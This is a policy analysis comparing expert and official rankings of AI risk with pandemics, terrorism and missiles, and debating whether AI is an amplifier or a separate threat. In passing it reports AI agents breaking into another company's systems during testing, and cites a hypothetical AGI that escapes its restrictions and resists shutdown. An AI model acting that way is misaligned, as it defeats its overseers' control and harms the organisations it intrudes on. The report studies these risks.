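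## AI compared with other threats over the next decade

Without comparable official scores, comparing AI with other threats over a decade requires separate studies. Only two of the five main studies list AI alongside other kinds of danger. The other three compare AI dangers with one another, but one uses the British scoring method, so its scores can be roughly compared with Britain's official ones.

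### Lists that include war and disease

In 2022, the US Congress asked for a broad comparison of dangers that could set back human civilisation or cause human extinction in the next 30 years. Its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to coordinate the assessment. RAND (2024) did the research for them.

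RAND studied six dangers: AI, asteroid and comet strikes, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. In a newsletter about the results, RAND reported that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. It expected the risk from volcanoes and asteroids to stay the same, so the increase had to come from one or more of the other four. These expected changes don't rank the dangers, because a small risk can grow quickly and still be smaller than a large one that stays constant.

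The six dangers also overlap. RAND's chapter on AI covers nuclear war and pandemics as possible results of AI, along with environmental damage, the breakdown of government and infrastructure, and people's loss of power over their own future. If someone used AI to design a virus, an analyst could count the deaths under AI or under pandemics, and that choice might change which of the two ranked higher.

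The assessment is now mainly of historical interest because it came out before companies had widely deployed AI agents. RAND has since published further work on AI catastrophes. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 US-based experts about which laws and policies would best prevent such events, but did not compare AI with the other five dangers again.

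A more recent ranking comes from the *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) by the World Economic Forum, which holds the yearly Davos meeting. The Forum says more than 1,300 people scored the severity of 33 global risks over two years and over ten. The survey measures opinion and doesn't represent the view of any government. The table shows where some of the risks ranked.

| Risk | Next two years | Next ten years |
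|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 4th | 1st |
| Loss of biodiversity | 26th | 2nd |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30th | 5th |
| Economic confrontation between countries | 1st | 19th |
| Armed conflict between states | 5th | Outside the top ten |

The World Economic Forum reports that AI rose further than any other risk between its short-term and long-term lists. It suggests that AI may rank low in the short term because people think the harm is still distant, or because they count it as part of a more immediate risk, such as war or misinformation. If the second explanation is right, AI's rank depends partly on how the Forum divided up its list. For example, a person who fears AI-made propaganda could score misinformation high and AI low.

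AI's rank also depends on how the Forum asks the question. When it asked people to name the top risk for 2026, AI came eighth, compared with 30th for the next two years. But only 4 per cent, a little over 50 people, chose it. A risk can rank high in that kind of vote if a small group is very worried about it, even if most people give it a low score for severity.

The ten-year list is an odd guide for a defence ministry because armed conflict is missing from the top ten, though a war between nuclear powers could do more damage than most of the risks ranked above it. Academics were the only professional group to include armed conflict, in tenth place. Respondents may have thought such a war unlikely, but readers can't tell because the survey ranks risks by severity and doesn't collect separate probabilities. AI's fifth place is good evidence that a broad group of people expect it to become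 much more harmful over the decade, but much weaker evidence that it will be more dangerous than war.

### Studies of AI dangers alone

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI dangers, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 areas of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons, was to cause a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to civilisation that is harder to measure, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

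The experts gave 18 of the 24 areas at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest figures were 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21 per cent for weapons and cyber attacks, and 18 per cent for concentration of power. The margins of error overlap, so another group of experts could easily rank these three differently. With practical safety measures in place, the number of areas with at least a 10 per cent chance fell to five.

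The experts also named national security, along with information and finance, as one of the three sectors most vulnerable to AI. The University of Queensland's announcement, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), opens by calling AI "a severe threat to national security". That fairly summarizes the experts' concern, but they didn't assess any threat other than AI, so their assessment doesn't show how AI ranks among the threats a government faces.

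*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, carried out in the spring and summer of 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Most had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. Asked for the top three threats from AI, 72 per cent included deliberate misuse by adversaries, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51 per cent. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually handing over decisions to AI tied for third with 39 per cent.

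The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent. They disagreed deeply, with the middle half of the answers running from 15 to 75 per cent. They might give higher figures now, because all the answers came in by 15 July, six days before OpenAI published its account of how its agents had broken into another company's systems.

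The Australian experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities first among their five AI threats. *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government by Good Ancestors, the charity that ran the study, gives the experts' views on likelihood and severity. They thought unreliable agents and the misuse of open-weight models were the most likely to cause harm, and that loss of control would cause the worst harm if it happened. Access to dangerous capabilities led on neither measure but scored fairly high on both, which is probably why it ranked first.

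The five studies differ in almost every respect that affects a ranking:

| Study | Sponsor | Method and sample | Time horizon | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | US Department of Homeland Security and FEMA | Review of research on six dangers | 30 years, with a view on the next ten | One of six dangers whose combined risk is likely to rise |
| World Economic Forum, January 2026 | The Forum itself | Survey of over 1,300 people on 33 risks | Two and ten years | 30th over two years, fifth over ten |
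| Good Ancestors, August 2025 | Good Ancestors, an Australian charity | 64 experts on five AI threats | Five years | 10–20% chance of at least moderate harm from loss of control |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, September 2026 | Institute for Security and Technology, with the Future of Life Institute | Survey of 111 practitioners | Ten years for AI outside human control | Median estimate of 33% |
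| Saeri and colleagues, June 2026 | Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Three rounds with 272 experts on 24 AI risks | Five years | At least a 10% chance of catastrophe in 18 areas |

### Converting five years into ten

A five-year probability has to be converted before it can be compared with a ten-year one. If an event has probability p of happening within five years and its yearly chance stays constant, the chance that it happens at least once in ten years is 1 − (1 − p)².

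The Australian five-year range for loss of control, 10 to 20 per cent, becomes 19 to 36 per cent over ten years (1 − 0.9² and 1 − 0.8²). Doubling the figures would give 20 and 40 per cent, which is slightly too high because it counts decades with an event in both halves twice.

The yearly chance of harm may well change, because AI systems are becoming more capable and organisations are giving them more access to computers and money. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032. The Australian study covers the years to 2030, so on that forecast the most capable systems would arrive after it ends, in the second half of the decade. If the chance of harm doubled in the second five years, the ten-year figure would be 28 to 52 per cent.

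Better safeguards could instead lower the yearly chance, for example if companies learn from this year's incidents or governments agree on limits. If the yearly chance halved in the second five years, the ten-year figure would be about 15 to 28 per cent. The same Australian estimate could therefore lead to a ten-year figure anywhere from about 15 to 52 per cent, depending on how the yearly chance changes.

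Disagreement among experts also affects the calculation. If half of them think loss of control is impossible and the other half give it a 40 per cent chance every five years, their average is 20 per cent, which the formula converts to 36 per cent over ten years. But if each half is equally likely to be right, the correct figure is 32 per cent, because the risk exists only if the worried half is right. Five years without a loss of control would be some evidence for the sceptics, and should lower the average for the next five years from 20 to 15 per cent.

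American practitioners' ten-year estimate of 33 per cent falls within the converted Australian range of 19 to 36 per cent, but this does not show that the groups agree, because they answered different questions. The Australians estimated the chance of at least moderate harm, such as ten deaths. The Americans estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control, which could happen without anyone being hurt.

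The Americans' other answers suggest that most of them did not equate the two. Only 26 per cent gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that killed over 10 million people before 2050, even though that period is more than twice as long. A government that quoted the 33 per cent as the chance of a disaster would be misreporting the survey.

### Loss of control beside a pandemic and a terrorist attack

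The Strategist compared the Australian results with official risks in the British register and wrote that the five AI threats all exceeded traditional security risks, such as terrorist attacks on public transport. The UK Government puts the chance of a severe pandemic at 5 to 25 per cent over five years and the chance of a terrorist attack in a publicly accessible place at more than 25 per cent over two years. Checking The Strategist's claim requires estimates over the same period, so the table converts all the figures, assuming that the yearly chance is constant.

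| Danger | Over two years | Over five years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, with at least moderate harm | 4–9% | 10–20% | 19–36% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, with at least moderate harm | 18–24% | 40–50% | 64–75% |
| Severe pandemic | 2–11% | 5–25% | 10–44% |
| Terrorist attack in a public place | Over 25% | Over 51% | Over 76% |

The Australian estimate for loss of control covers the same period as the British estimate for pandemics, but not the British estimate for terrorism. Over the same two years, a terrorist attack is at least three times as likely as loss of control, although comparing the British 25 per cent directly with the Australian 10 to 20 per cent would make it seem only slightly likelier.

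Loss of control over AI scores 4 for likelihood, the same as a pandemic, when assessed over five years. If officials assessed it over two years instead, as they do for hostile threats, its likelihood of 4 to 9 per cent would straddle the boundary between a 3 and a 4, so its score could drop even if nobody thought the danger had changed.

A terrorist attack is more likely than loss of control over AI, but loss of control might do more harm. British officials rate the impact of a terrorist attack in a public place at 4 out of 5, one level below a pandemic. The median Australian expert thought that loss of control, if it happened, could be catastrophic, meaning more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs. Whether AI "exceeds" terrorism therefore depends on how much weight a government gives to likelihood and to harm.

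The top impact level has no upper limit, so AI's match with a pandemic looks closer than it is. In the British pandemic scenario, half the population, or roughly 35 million people, falls ill. Even if the disease killed only one in a thousand of them, about 35,000 people would die. An AI accident that killed 1,100 people would also count as catastrophic in the Australian study, with about one-thirtieth as many deaths.

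The Australian experts also judged severity separately from the 10 to 20 per cent chance of at least moderate harm. If half of the accidents causing at least moderate harm were catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophic accident would be 5 to 10 per cent over five years, which still scores a 4. If only one in five were, the chance would be 2 to 4 per cent, which scores a 3. The study doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth. Good Ancestors reports that 54 per cent of the experts warned of catastrophic harm, but that is a share of experts, not of accidents.

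The figures suggest that loss of control over AI is roughly as likely as a pandemic, though its impact is quite uncertain. Access to dangerous capabilities shouldn't be treated as a separate threat from terrorism, because the two overlap. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack would belong in both rows of the table.

### Missiles that analysts can count

American intelligence agencies have a much firmer basis for some of their other long-term forecasts. ODNI expects the number of missiles able to strike the United States to rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, an increase of about 20 per cent a year. It names China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan as countries developing such weapons.

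The same assessment contains no comparable figure for AI, although ODNI gives figures for some other threats. For example, it estimates that al-Qaeda has 15,000 to 28,000 members and Islamic State has 12,000 to 18,000.

Missiles are easier to count than AI models because countries have to build them in factories, test them and deploy them, and satellites can often detect the results. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can copy it as often as they like, so the number of models would be a poor measure of the danger. Measures of what the models can do would be more useful, such as the British tests of the length of cyber tasks an AI can complete.

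The missile forecast shows how much damage other countries could do, but not how likely they are to attack. ODNI gives no probability of a missile strike and writes that America's nuclear weapons continue to keep the country safe. Russia has had thousands of nuclear warheads for decades without firing one at the United States. A fivefold rise in missiles need not mean a fivefold rise in the chance of an attack, and 3,000 missiles could already do terrible damage.

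It is easier to justify spending on a threat that can be counted. A general can show Congress the number of missiles projected for 2035 and ask for enough interceptors to stop them. An official worried about AI can cite only expert opinion, and the experts' estimates differ by a factor of five.

### Who the experts were

Like the Australian panel, the American survey drew heavily on people who may take AI's dangers more seriously than others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, then asked them to suggest others. They acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. More than 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Fewer than a third of the 350 people invited completed the survey, and those with little interest in AI had less reason to spend up to 50 minutes on it.

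Some of the sponsors also have strong views on AI. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the American survey, has organised a public call to prohibit developing superintelligent AI until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Good Ancestors used the Australian results to argue for a national AI law and a safety institute. A sponsor can influence a survey by deciding what it asks about, though this advocacy does not show that anyone distorted the answers. The American think tank states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

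Saeri and colleagues had a wider panel, which included people from banks and other large companies, university researchers, government policymakers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Members came from 37 countries, and two worked for the bank that funded the study, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The bank reviewed the study's design but did not influence the analysis.

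The studies also share people, so they are less independent than they appear. Many of the panel's members co-wrote the paper by Saeri and colleagues. Its co-authors include Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the American survey; Greg Sadler, the lead author of the Australian one; and Elie Alhajjar, who co-wrote RAND's 2026 work on AI catastrophes. A few shared members can't have changed the average of 272 answers much. But the field is small, and its members read the same research and hear one another's arguments, so similar results from several surveys are weaker confirmation than if the groups had never met.

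The World Economic Forum's respondents come from business, government, universities and other fields, so they have less reason to favour any one danger. But few people know enough about volcanoes, debt, disease and AI to judge all of them well. Even on a panel with specialists in every danger, the specialists would need to defend their estimates to one another.

### What the experts were judging

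Unlike the British register, the AI surveys mostly used short descriptions of each danger, so respondents could imagine different events. One expert who reads "loss of control" may picture an agent deleting a hospital's records, while another may picture human extinction. Their estimates could be far apart even if they agreed about how AI will behave. This may explain part of the wide spread in the American answers.

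Some of the 24 areas in the Delphi study are particularly hard to score, including harm to AI systems themselves, if they turn out to have welfare. The scoring guide had no category for this, so the researchers asked the experts to adapt the one for human rights. Several experts said their scores mostly reflected confusion about the question.

The definition of catastrophe is a more serious problem because it treats very different harms as equal. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses is enough, which implies a value of $100,000 per life. American regulators typically value a life at more than $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that standard, $100 billion is equivalent to about 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the other threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused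 on whichever was easiest to quantify. Two experts could both have answered 20 per cent, one expecting a costly financial crash and the other a deadly virus.

Forecasts of AI risk depend heavily on how the harm is defined. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier tournament in which forecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at roughly 3 per cent. That is far below the new study's figures, although it covers a much longer period. The two results are compatible because a $100 billion loss is much more likely than human extinction.

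Surveys that cover only AI also give researchers nothing to check the answers against. Some people give high probabilities to everything. If researchers also asked about a danger with a long record, such as a major flood, they could see whether the same people overestimated that too and adjust for it. Without such a question, a figure of 20 per cent may reflect the size of the danger or only how respondents tend to estimate probabilities.

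The estimates for the 24 areas can't be combined into a single probability of an AI catastrophe by late 2030, because the areas overlap and nobody has measured by how much. An AI that helped to make a biological weapon, for example, would fit under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the areas were independent, with 18 at 10 per cent and six at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 89 per cent. If they all described the same event, it would be about 22 per cent, the highest estimate for any one area. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A government could reasonably use them to decide which AI dangers to study first, but not to decide whether AI should rank above or below a pandemic.

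## Whether AI is a separate threat or an amplifier

Even with reliable probabilities, officials would have to decide which harms to attribute to AI before they could rank it. If a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's computers, officials could record the damage under crime, cyber attacks or AI. Some officials and scholars think AI mostly amplifies what states, criminals and terrorists already do. Others consider it a distinct threat, because AI systems could cause grave harm without a hostile user. Still others worry most about a rival country taking the lead in AI.

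Many people hold more than one of these views. In *Remarks of Katherine Sutton* (2026), the US Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy called AI a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber operations, which fits the amplifier view. She also said American forces had to learn and adopt AI faster than their rivals.

### AI as an amplifier

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the fullest case for the amplifier view. In it, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies. They expect terrorists to find some use for language models, as most people do, but write that this does not make bioterrorism an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk".

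The argument for treating AI as an amplifier depends on defences working best outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email may have no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. Similarly, controls on dangerous materials and equipment obstruct bioterrorists whether or not they use a chatbot. If the defences are the same, a government gains little by listing AI separately, and it may neglect those defences in favour of measures aimed only at AI.

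Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" to describe the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected uncertainty about the asteroid's path, which further measurements resolved. Research might likewise show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. A risk can be speculative in this sense without being small, and astronomers were right to track the asteroid while they were unsure.

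The essay leaves out military AI, which it describes as a real concern that needs separate study. That is a large omission for anyone using the essay to rank threats to a country.

The journalist Derek Thompson challenged them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted much of their account of AI's economic effects but was more worried than they were about its dangers. He doubted that earlier technologies were a good guide to AI, because AI systems develop abilities their makers did not expect.

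Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They agreed that misuse was a real danger and that hospitals, schools and power grids had weak defences. But they argued that restricting the best models would gain only a few months. They preferred to spend on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

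Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years and are free to download, yet they have mainly helped defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet was less reassuring, since 15-year-olds brought down major websites before defences caught up. These precedents support optimism about the long run more than about the next two years.

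### AI as a distinct threat

Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, described AI as a possible actor in its own right in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that at least matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. He imagined a system with advanced programming skills that, without the involvement of a foreign state or terrorist, escapes its restrictions and resists being switched off because it could not achieve its objective once it was off.

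Stix and colleagues argue that an AI system could cause a loss of control without having aims of its own. A malfunction could be enough if the system had sufficient access to important networks and permission to act on them. Researchers might therefore learn to give AI the right goals and still not remove the danger.

As organisations give AI more access, Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a single fault could set off a disaster. They think society is very likely to face such a threat eventually, but even an improbable event becomes likely over a long enough period. An event with a steady 0.1 per cent chance each year has about a 1 per cent chance of happening within ten years and a 90 per cent chance within about 2,300 years. Their argument therefore gives governments a reason to prepare, but little help in ranking the danger over the next decade.

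Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that badly behaved systems fail early. A company whose robot stole paperclips instead of buying them would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. This year's incident at OpenAI partly tests that claim. The agents broke into another company's systems while still in training and testing, so they did harm before anyone had trusted them with important work, but people did notice and stop them. The incident is better evidence against relying on early tests than against people's ability to regain control.

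The two sides disagree less about precautions. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, and Narayanan and Kapoor endorse the same rule, an old one in computer security known as least privilege. A hospital could follow it without deciding whether AI is a distinct threat.

### A rival's lead as the main danger

At a 2025 AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to strengthen their armed forces, spying and surveillance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the speech as an example of officials treating AI leadership as a matter of national security. On this view, a rival with better AI could become stronger in many fields at once and put pressure on other countries without attacking them.

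The best-known version of this argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and a technology executive. They compare AI with nuclear weapons and reject the more comforting comparison with electricity. They expect a superpower to threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects before the rival could gain a permanent advantage. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea against its critics.

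The political scientist James Fearon thinks the nuclear comparison exaggerates what an AI lead could achieve. His essay is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that a nuclear-armed country could still destroy some of an invader's cities, however good the invader's AI was. If AI could hack the systems that control nuclear weapons, the defender could disconnect them from outside networks. If AI made the invader's missile defences nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the invader's country, as criminals do with drugs.

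Fearon worries more that AI will give individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction and better ways to spread distrust. He sees both as existing trends that AI would speed up, so on these points he supports the amplifier view. He offers no considered opinion on whether AI could itself become a dangerous actor. His deterrence argument is less comforting for countries without nuclear weapons and does not cover the economic losses that ODNI fears.

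Even if Fearon is right, a government could attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a decisive weapon, as Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that the race itself is the danger because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable, because the riskiest time is a long period in which nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is.

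These disagreements matter for policy because a government that ranks a rival's lead in AI as the top threat has a strong reason not to slow its own companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* warns that equating AI leadership with national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Those who fear losing control of AI would want to slow those companies down. The two sides could find some common ground in Mitre's testimony to senators that, historically, adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it first, which makes it less urgent to win by a few months.

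### What the nuclear comparison can show

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has many civilian uses, is digital and hard to detect, and is developed by private companies. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, and sometimes because of them. For example, the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, partly because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Although chips are very different from bombs, China might reject an AI treaty for the same reason.

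*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats nuclear arms control as a useful model, partly because advances in military AI could pose comparable, "existential-level" risks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that military AI is a special case, but they prefer to compare accidents with civilian AI to those with nuclear power. Countries did not race to build reactors in the same way they raced to build bombs, because a country that neglected reactor safety would suffer most of the harm itself. That reasoning is less convincing for an AI agent that can cross a border in seconds, since much of the harm could fall on other countries.

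Neither comparison gives officials a likelihood. It may be reasonable to fear that AI could do as much damage as a nuclear war, but officials would still not know whether the chance of that is 10 per cent or one in a million.

### How governments come to call AI a threat

Political scientists call it "securitisation" when leaders persuade others to treat a subject as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. On this theory, a danger, whether minor or serious, becomes a security issue only once leaders persuade others to see it as one, which can take years.

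Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, applied the theory to official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China. Of the words that appeared near "safety", the one most strongly associated with it was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. They concluded that the three governments use similar words but regulate different things. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to improve, and China as part of the machinery of society.

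Part of the difference may come from language, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Even so, the study gives reason to compare national reviews carefully. If two governments both rank "AI safety" near the top, one may mean reliable software and the other may mean an absence of unrest.

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of cybersecurity and international affairs, argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that AI companies and defence contractors both profit from frightening predictions about AGI. He thinks the real dangers are more ordinary, such as commanders who expect too much of automated systems or officers who rely on AI so heavily that they lose their own judgement.

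Lindsay also put the chance of AGI arriving by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero, partly because computers "don't give a damn" about anything. But an AI agent doesn't have to care about its work to break into a network, as OpenAI's agents did a few months after he wrote. His point about commercial motives is stronger and is a good reason to check who benefits from a warning, though a company can also profit from a true warning.

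### Why the choice changes AI's rank

Suppose again that AI raises the chance of each of ten unrelated emergencies from 10 to 15 per cent. If each emergency would cost £1 billion, its expected harm (the chance multiplied by the cost) rises from £100 million to £150 million. AI adds £500 million of expected harm across all ten, but no single row shows that total.

Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that people lose control of an AI system, at a cost of £20 billion. The expected harm is £200 million, which is less than half of what AI adds to the other ten, but it is much easier to see because it can have its own row.

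The table shows how AI would compare with a flood risk with an expected harm of £400 million. The totals cover only the ten emergencies and loss of control.

| How officials count AI | Expected harm in AI's row | AI's rank against the flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No row for AI; loss of control left out | None | Unranked | £1.5 billion |
| A row for loss of control only | £200 million | Below | £1.7 billion |
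| A row for all of AI's effects, subtracted from the other ten | £700 million | Above | £1.7 billion |
| A row for all of AI's effects, without subtracting them | £700 million | Above | £2.2 billion |

AI moves from below the flood to above it in the ranking, although the technology has not changed. The result is also sensitive to the least certain number in the example, the chance of losing control of AI. If that chance were 2.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, loss of control would add as much expected harm as AI's effects on the other ten dangers combined. Experts' estimates of the chance differ by more than that.

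Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities for AI risks have no sound basis, because there is neither a long record of similar events nor a precise model. They prefer policies that would help whichever forecast turned out to be right. That is sensible advice for choosing precautions, but a government that ranks its threats still has to decide where to put AI or whether to leave it out.

Adding up AI's effects on individual threats may still underestimate its overall effect. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that focusing on specific threats can give the false impression that dealing with each one makes a government safe. AI might also change the conditions in which all of them develop, for example by making every kind of weapon quicker to design.

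### Double counting and gaps in responsibility

In the last row of the table, officials count £500 million twice, once under AI and once under the ten emergencies. Double counting can make AI look more dangerous than it is, and two departments may ask for money to prevent the same attack. The British government's long-term analysis has separate entries for AI, cyber threats, terrorism, organised crime and fraud, so a deepfake scam could fall under several of them. This overlap would distort the total if officials began to score the entries.

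Subtracting AI's share of the risk is harder than the table makes it look, because attacks have several causes. Suppose AI and outdated software together give an attack on a hospital a 15 per cent chance of success. Without AI the chance would be 10 per cent, and with AI but up-to-date software it would be 4 per cent. AI then accounts for 5 percentage points and the outdated software for 11, which add up to more than the total of 15. Officials can estimate how much AI adds, but if they give every cause its own row, the rows may not add up to the total risk.

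Leaving AI out of the list creates a different problem, because some of its risks may then be no one's responsibility. The Strategist reported that Australia's medicines regulator is well placed to deal with AI in medical devices and its aviation regulator with AI in aircraft, but that no one is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI.

Such a gap can stop a government from taking precautions that are clearly worthwhile. In the invented example, suppose a £100 million programme to test AI models would halve the expected harm that AI adds to the ten emergencies, saving £250 million. Each of the ten departments responsible would save only £25 million, so none would pay for the programme alone, and without someone responsible for AI, nobody has the job of asking them to share the cost.

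*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a law that would give one US agency oversight of security threats from AI systems after their release. It models the plan on rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to spread defences across many organisations, so that one failure doesn't disable them all. They concede that this requires cooperation between agencies, which the US government is not good at.

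Britain's science department is responsible for AI, but preparing for an emergency involves many others. When an MP asked how the government was coordinating its preparations for loss of control over AI, Narayan replied in March 2026 that many experts took the possibility seriously, and he cited research at the AI Security Institute, according to Parallel Parliament. Research can show what to prepare for, but in an emergency someone also has to be able to give orders to hospitals, power companies and the police.

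### Testing the definition on three cases

AI is a separate threat if it would still pose a danger even if no existing adversary used it. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* defines a threat differently, as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". The table applies both definitions to three cases.

| Case | Would the danger remain without a hostile user? | Is it a threat by the British definition? |
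|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI to hack a hospital | No | Yes |
| An army's autonomous weapon fires at the wrong target | Yes | No |
| An AI system escapes its developer's control | Yes | Only if an AI system can have intent |

An AI-assisted hack is better classed as an amplified crime than as a distinct threat, because there is no attack without the criminal. This applies even if the hacker is a teenager who could never have attacked anyone without AI. Read literally, the word "existing" would make his attack a distinct threat, because he was not an adversary before. It makes more sense to ask whether the danger needs any hostile user, old or new.

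Weapon accidents pass the test, since a weapon can kill the wrong people without an enemy using it. But the danger is older than modern AI. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot system mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile, and its crew shot the jet down, killing both airmen. AI could amplify this old danger by making such accidents more common, even with no enemy involved. Passing the test means only that a danger doesn't depend on hostility, so officials have to decide separately whether it is new.

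Investigators would also have to find out what went wrong. Stix and colleagues found that American defence documents use "loss of control" both for adversaries taking over an autonomous weapon and for mishaps in air combat. If an enemy had hacked the weapon, the same deaths would belong under cyber attack or war.

Loss of control passes the test easily and has little precedent. It fits awkwardly under both the British definition and the one Norway's PST uses, because both depend on whether an AI system can have intentions. If an AI system disabled a hospital, the hospital would need the same help whether or not the system had intentions.

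A danger should not rank higher just because it is a separate threat rather than an amplified one. An AI agent that accidentally deletes a council's parking records is a separate threat but a trivial one, while a pandemic that terrorists started with AI's help would be an amplified threat and could kill millions.

### Using both labels in one review

A review can call AI both a separate threat and an amplifier as long as officials apply the labels to different harms. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI an amplifier of terrorism and list uncontrolled AI as a separate threat alongside rival states. Mitre's five problems also include rivals, newly capable amateurs and independent AI systems. In spoken remarks, Mitre urged the government to prepare both for a loss of control and for China getting ahead.

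Officials could leave AI-assisted attacks in a register's existing rows and use the AI row only for harm that needs no hostile user. They could also publish an estimate of how much AI adds to the other rows, with a note that readers should not add it to the total. In the invented example, the AI row would show £200 million and the estimate would be £500 million. Readers could see that AI mattered more than the flood, and the total would still be correct.

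A rival's gradual lead in AI fits more naturally in a security strategy or a long-term analysis than in a row. Officials would still have to consider it together with the AI row, because a response to one danger can make another worse. Suppose they could put a figure on a rival's lead, and faster development at home would cut the chance of a £5 billion loss from 10 to 6 per cent, saving £200 million in expected harm. If the same speed-up raised the chance of a £20 billion loss of control from 1 to 3 per cent, it would add £400 million in expected harm. An official responsible only for competition with the rival would count only the saving and recommend going faster.
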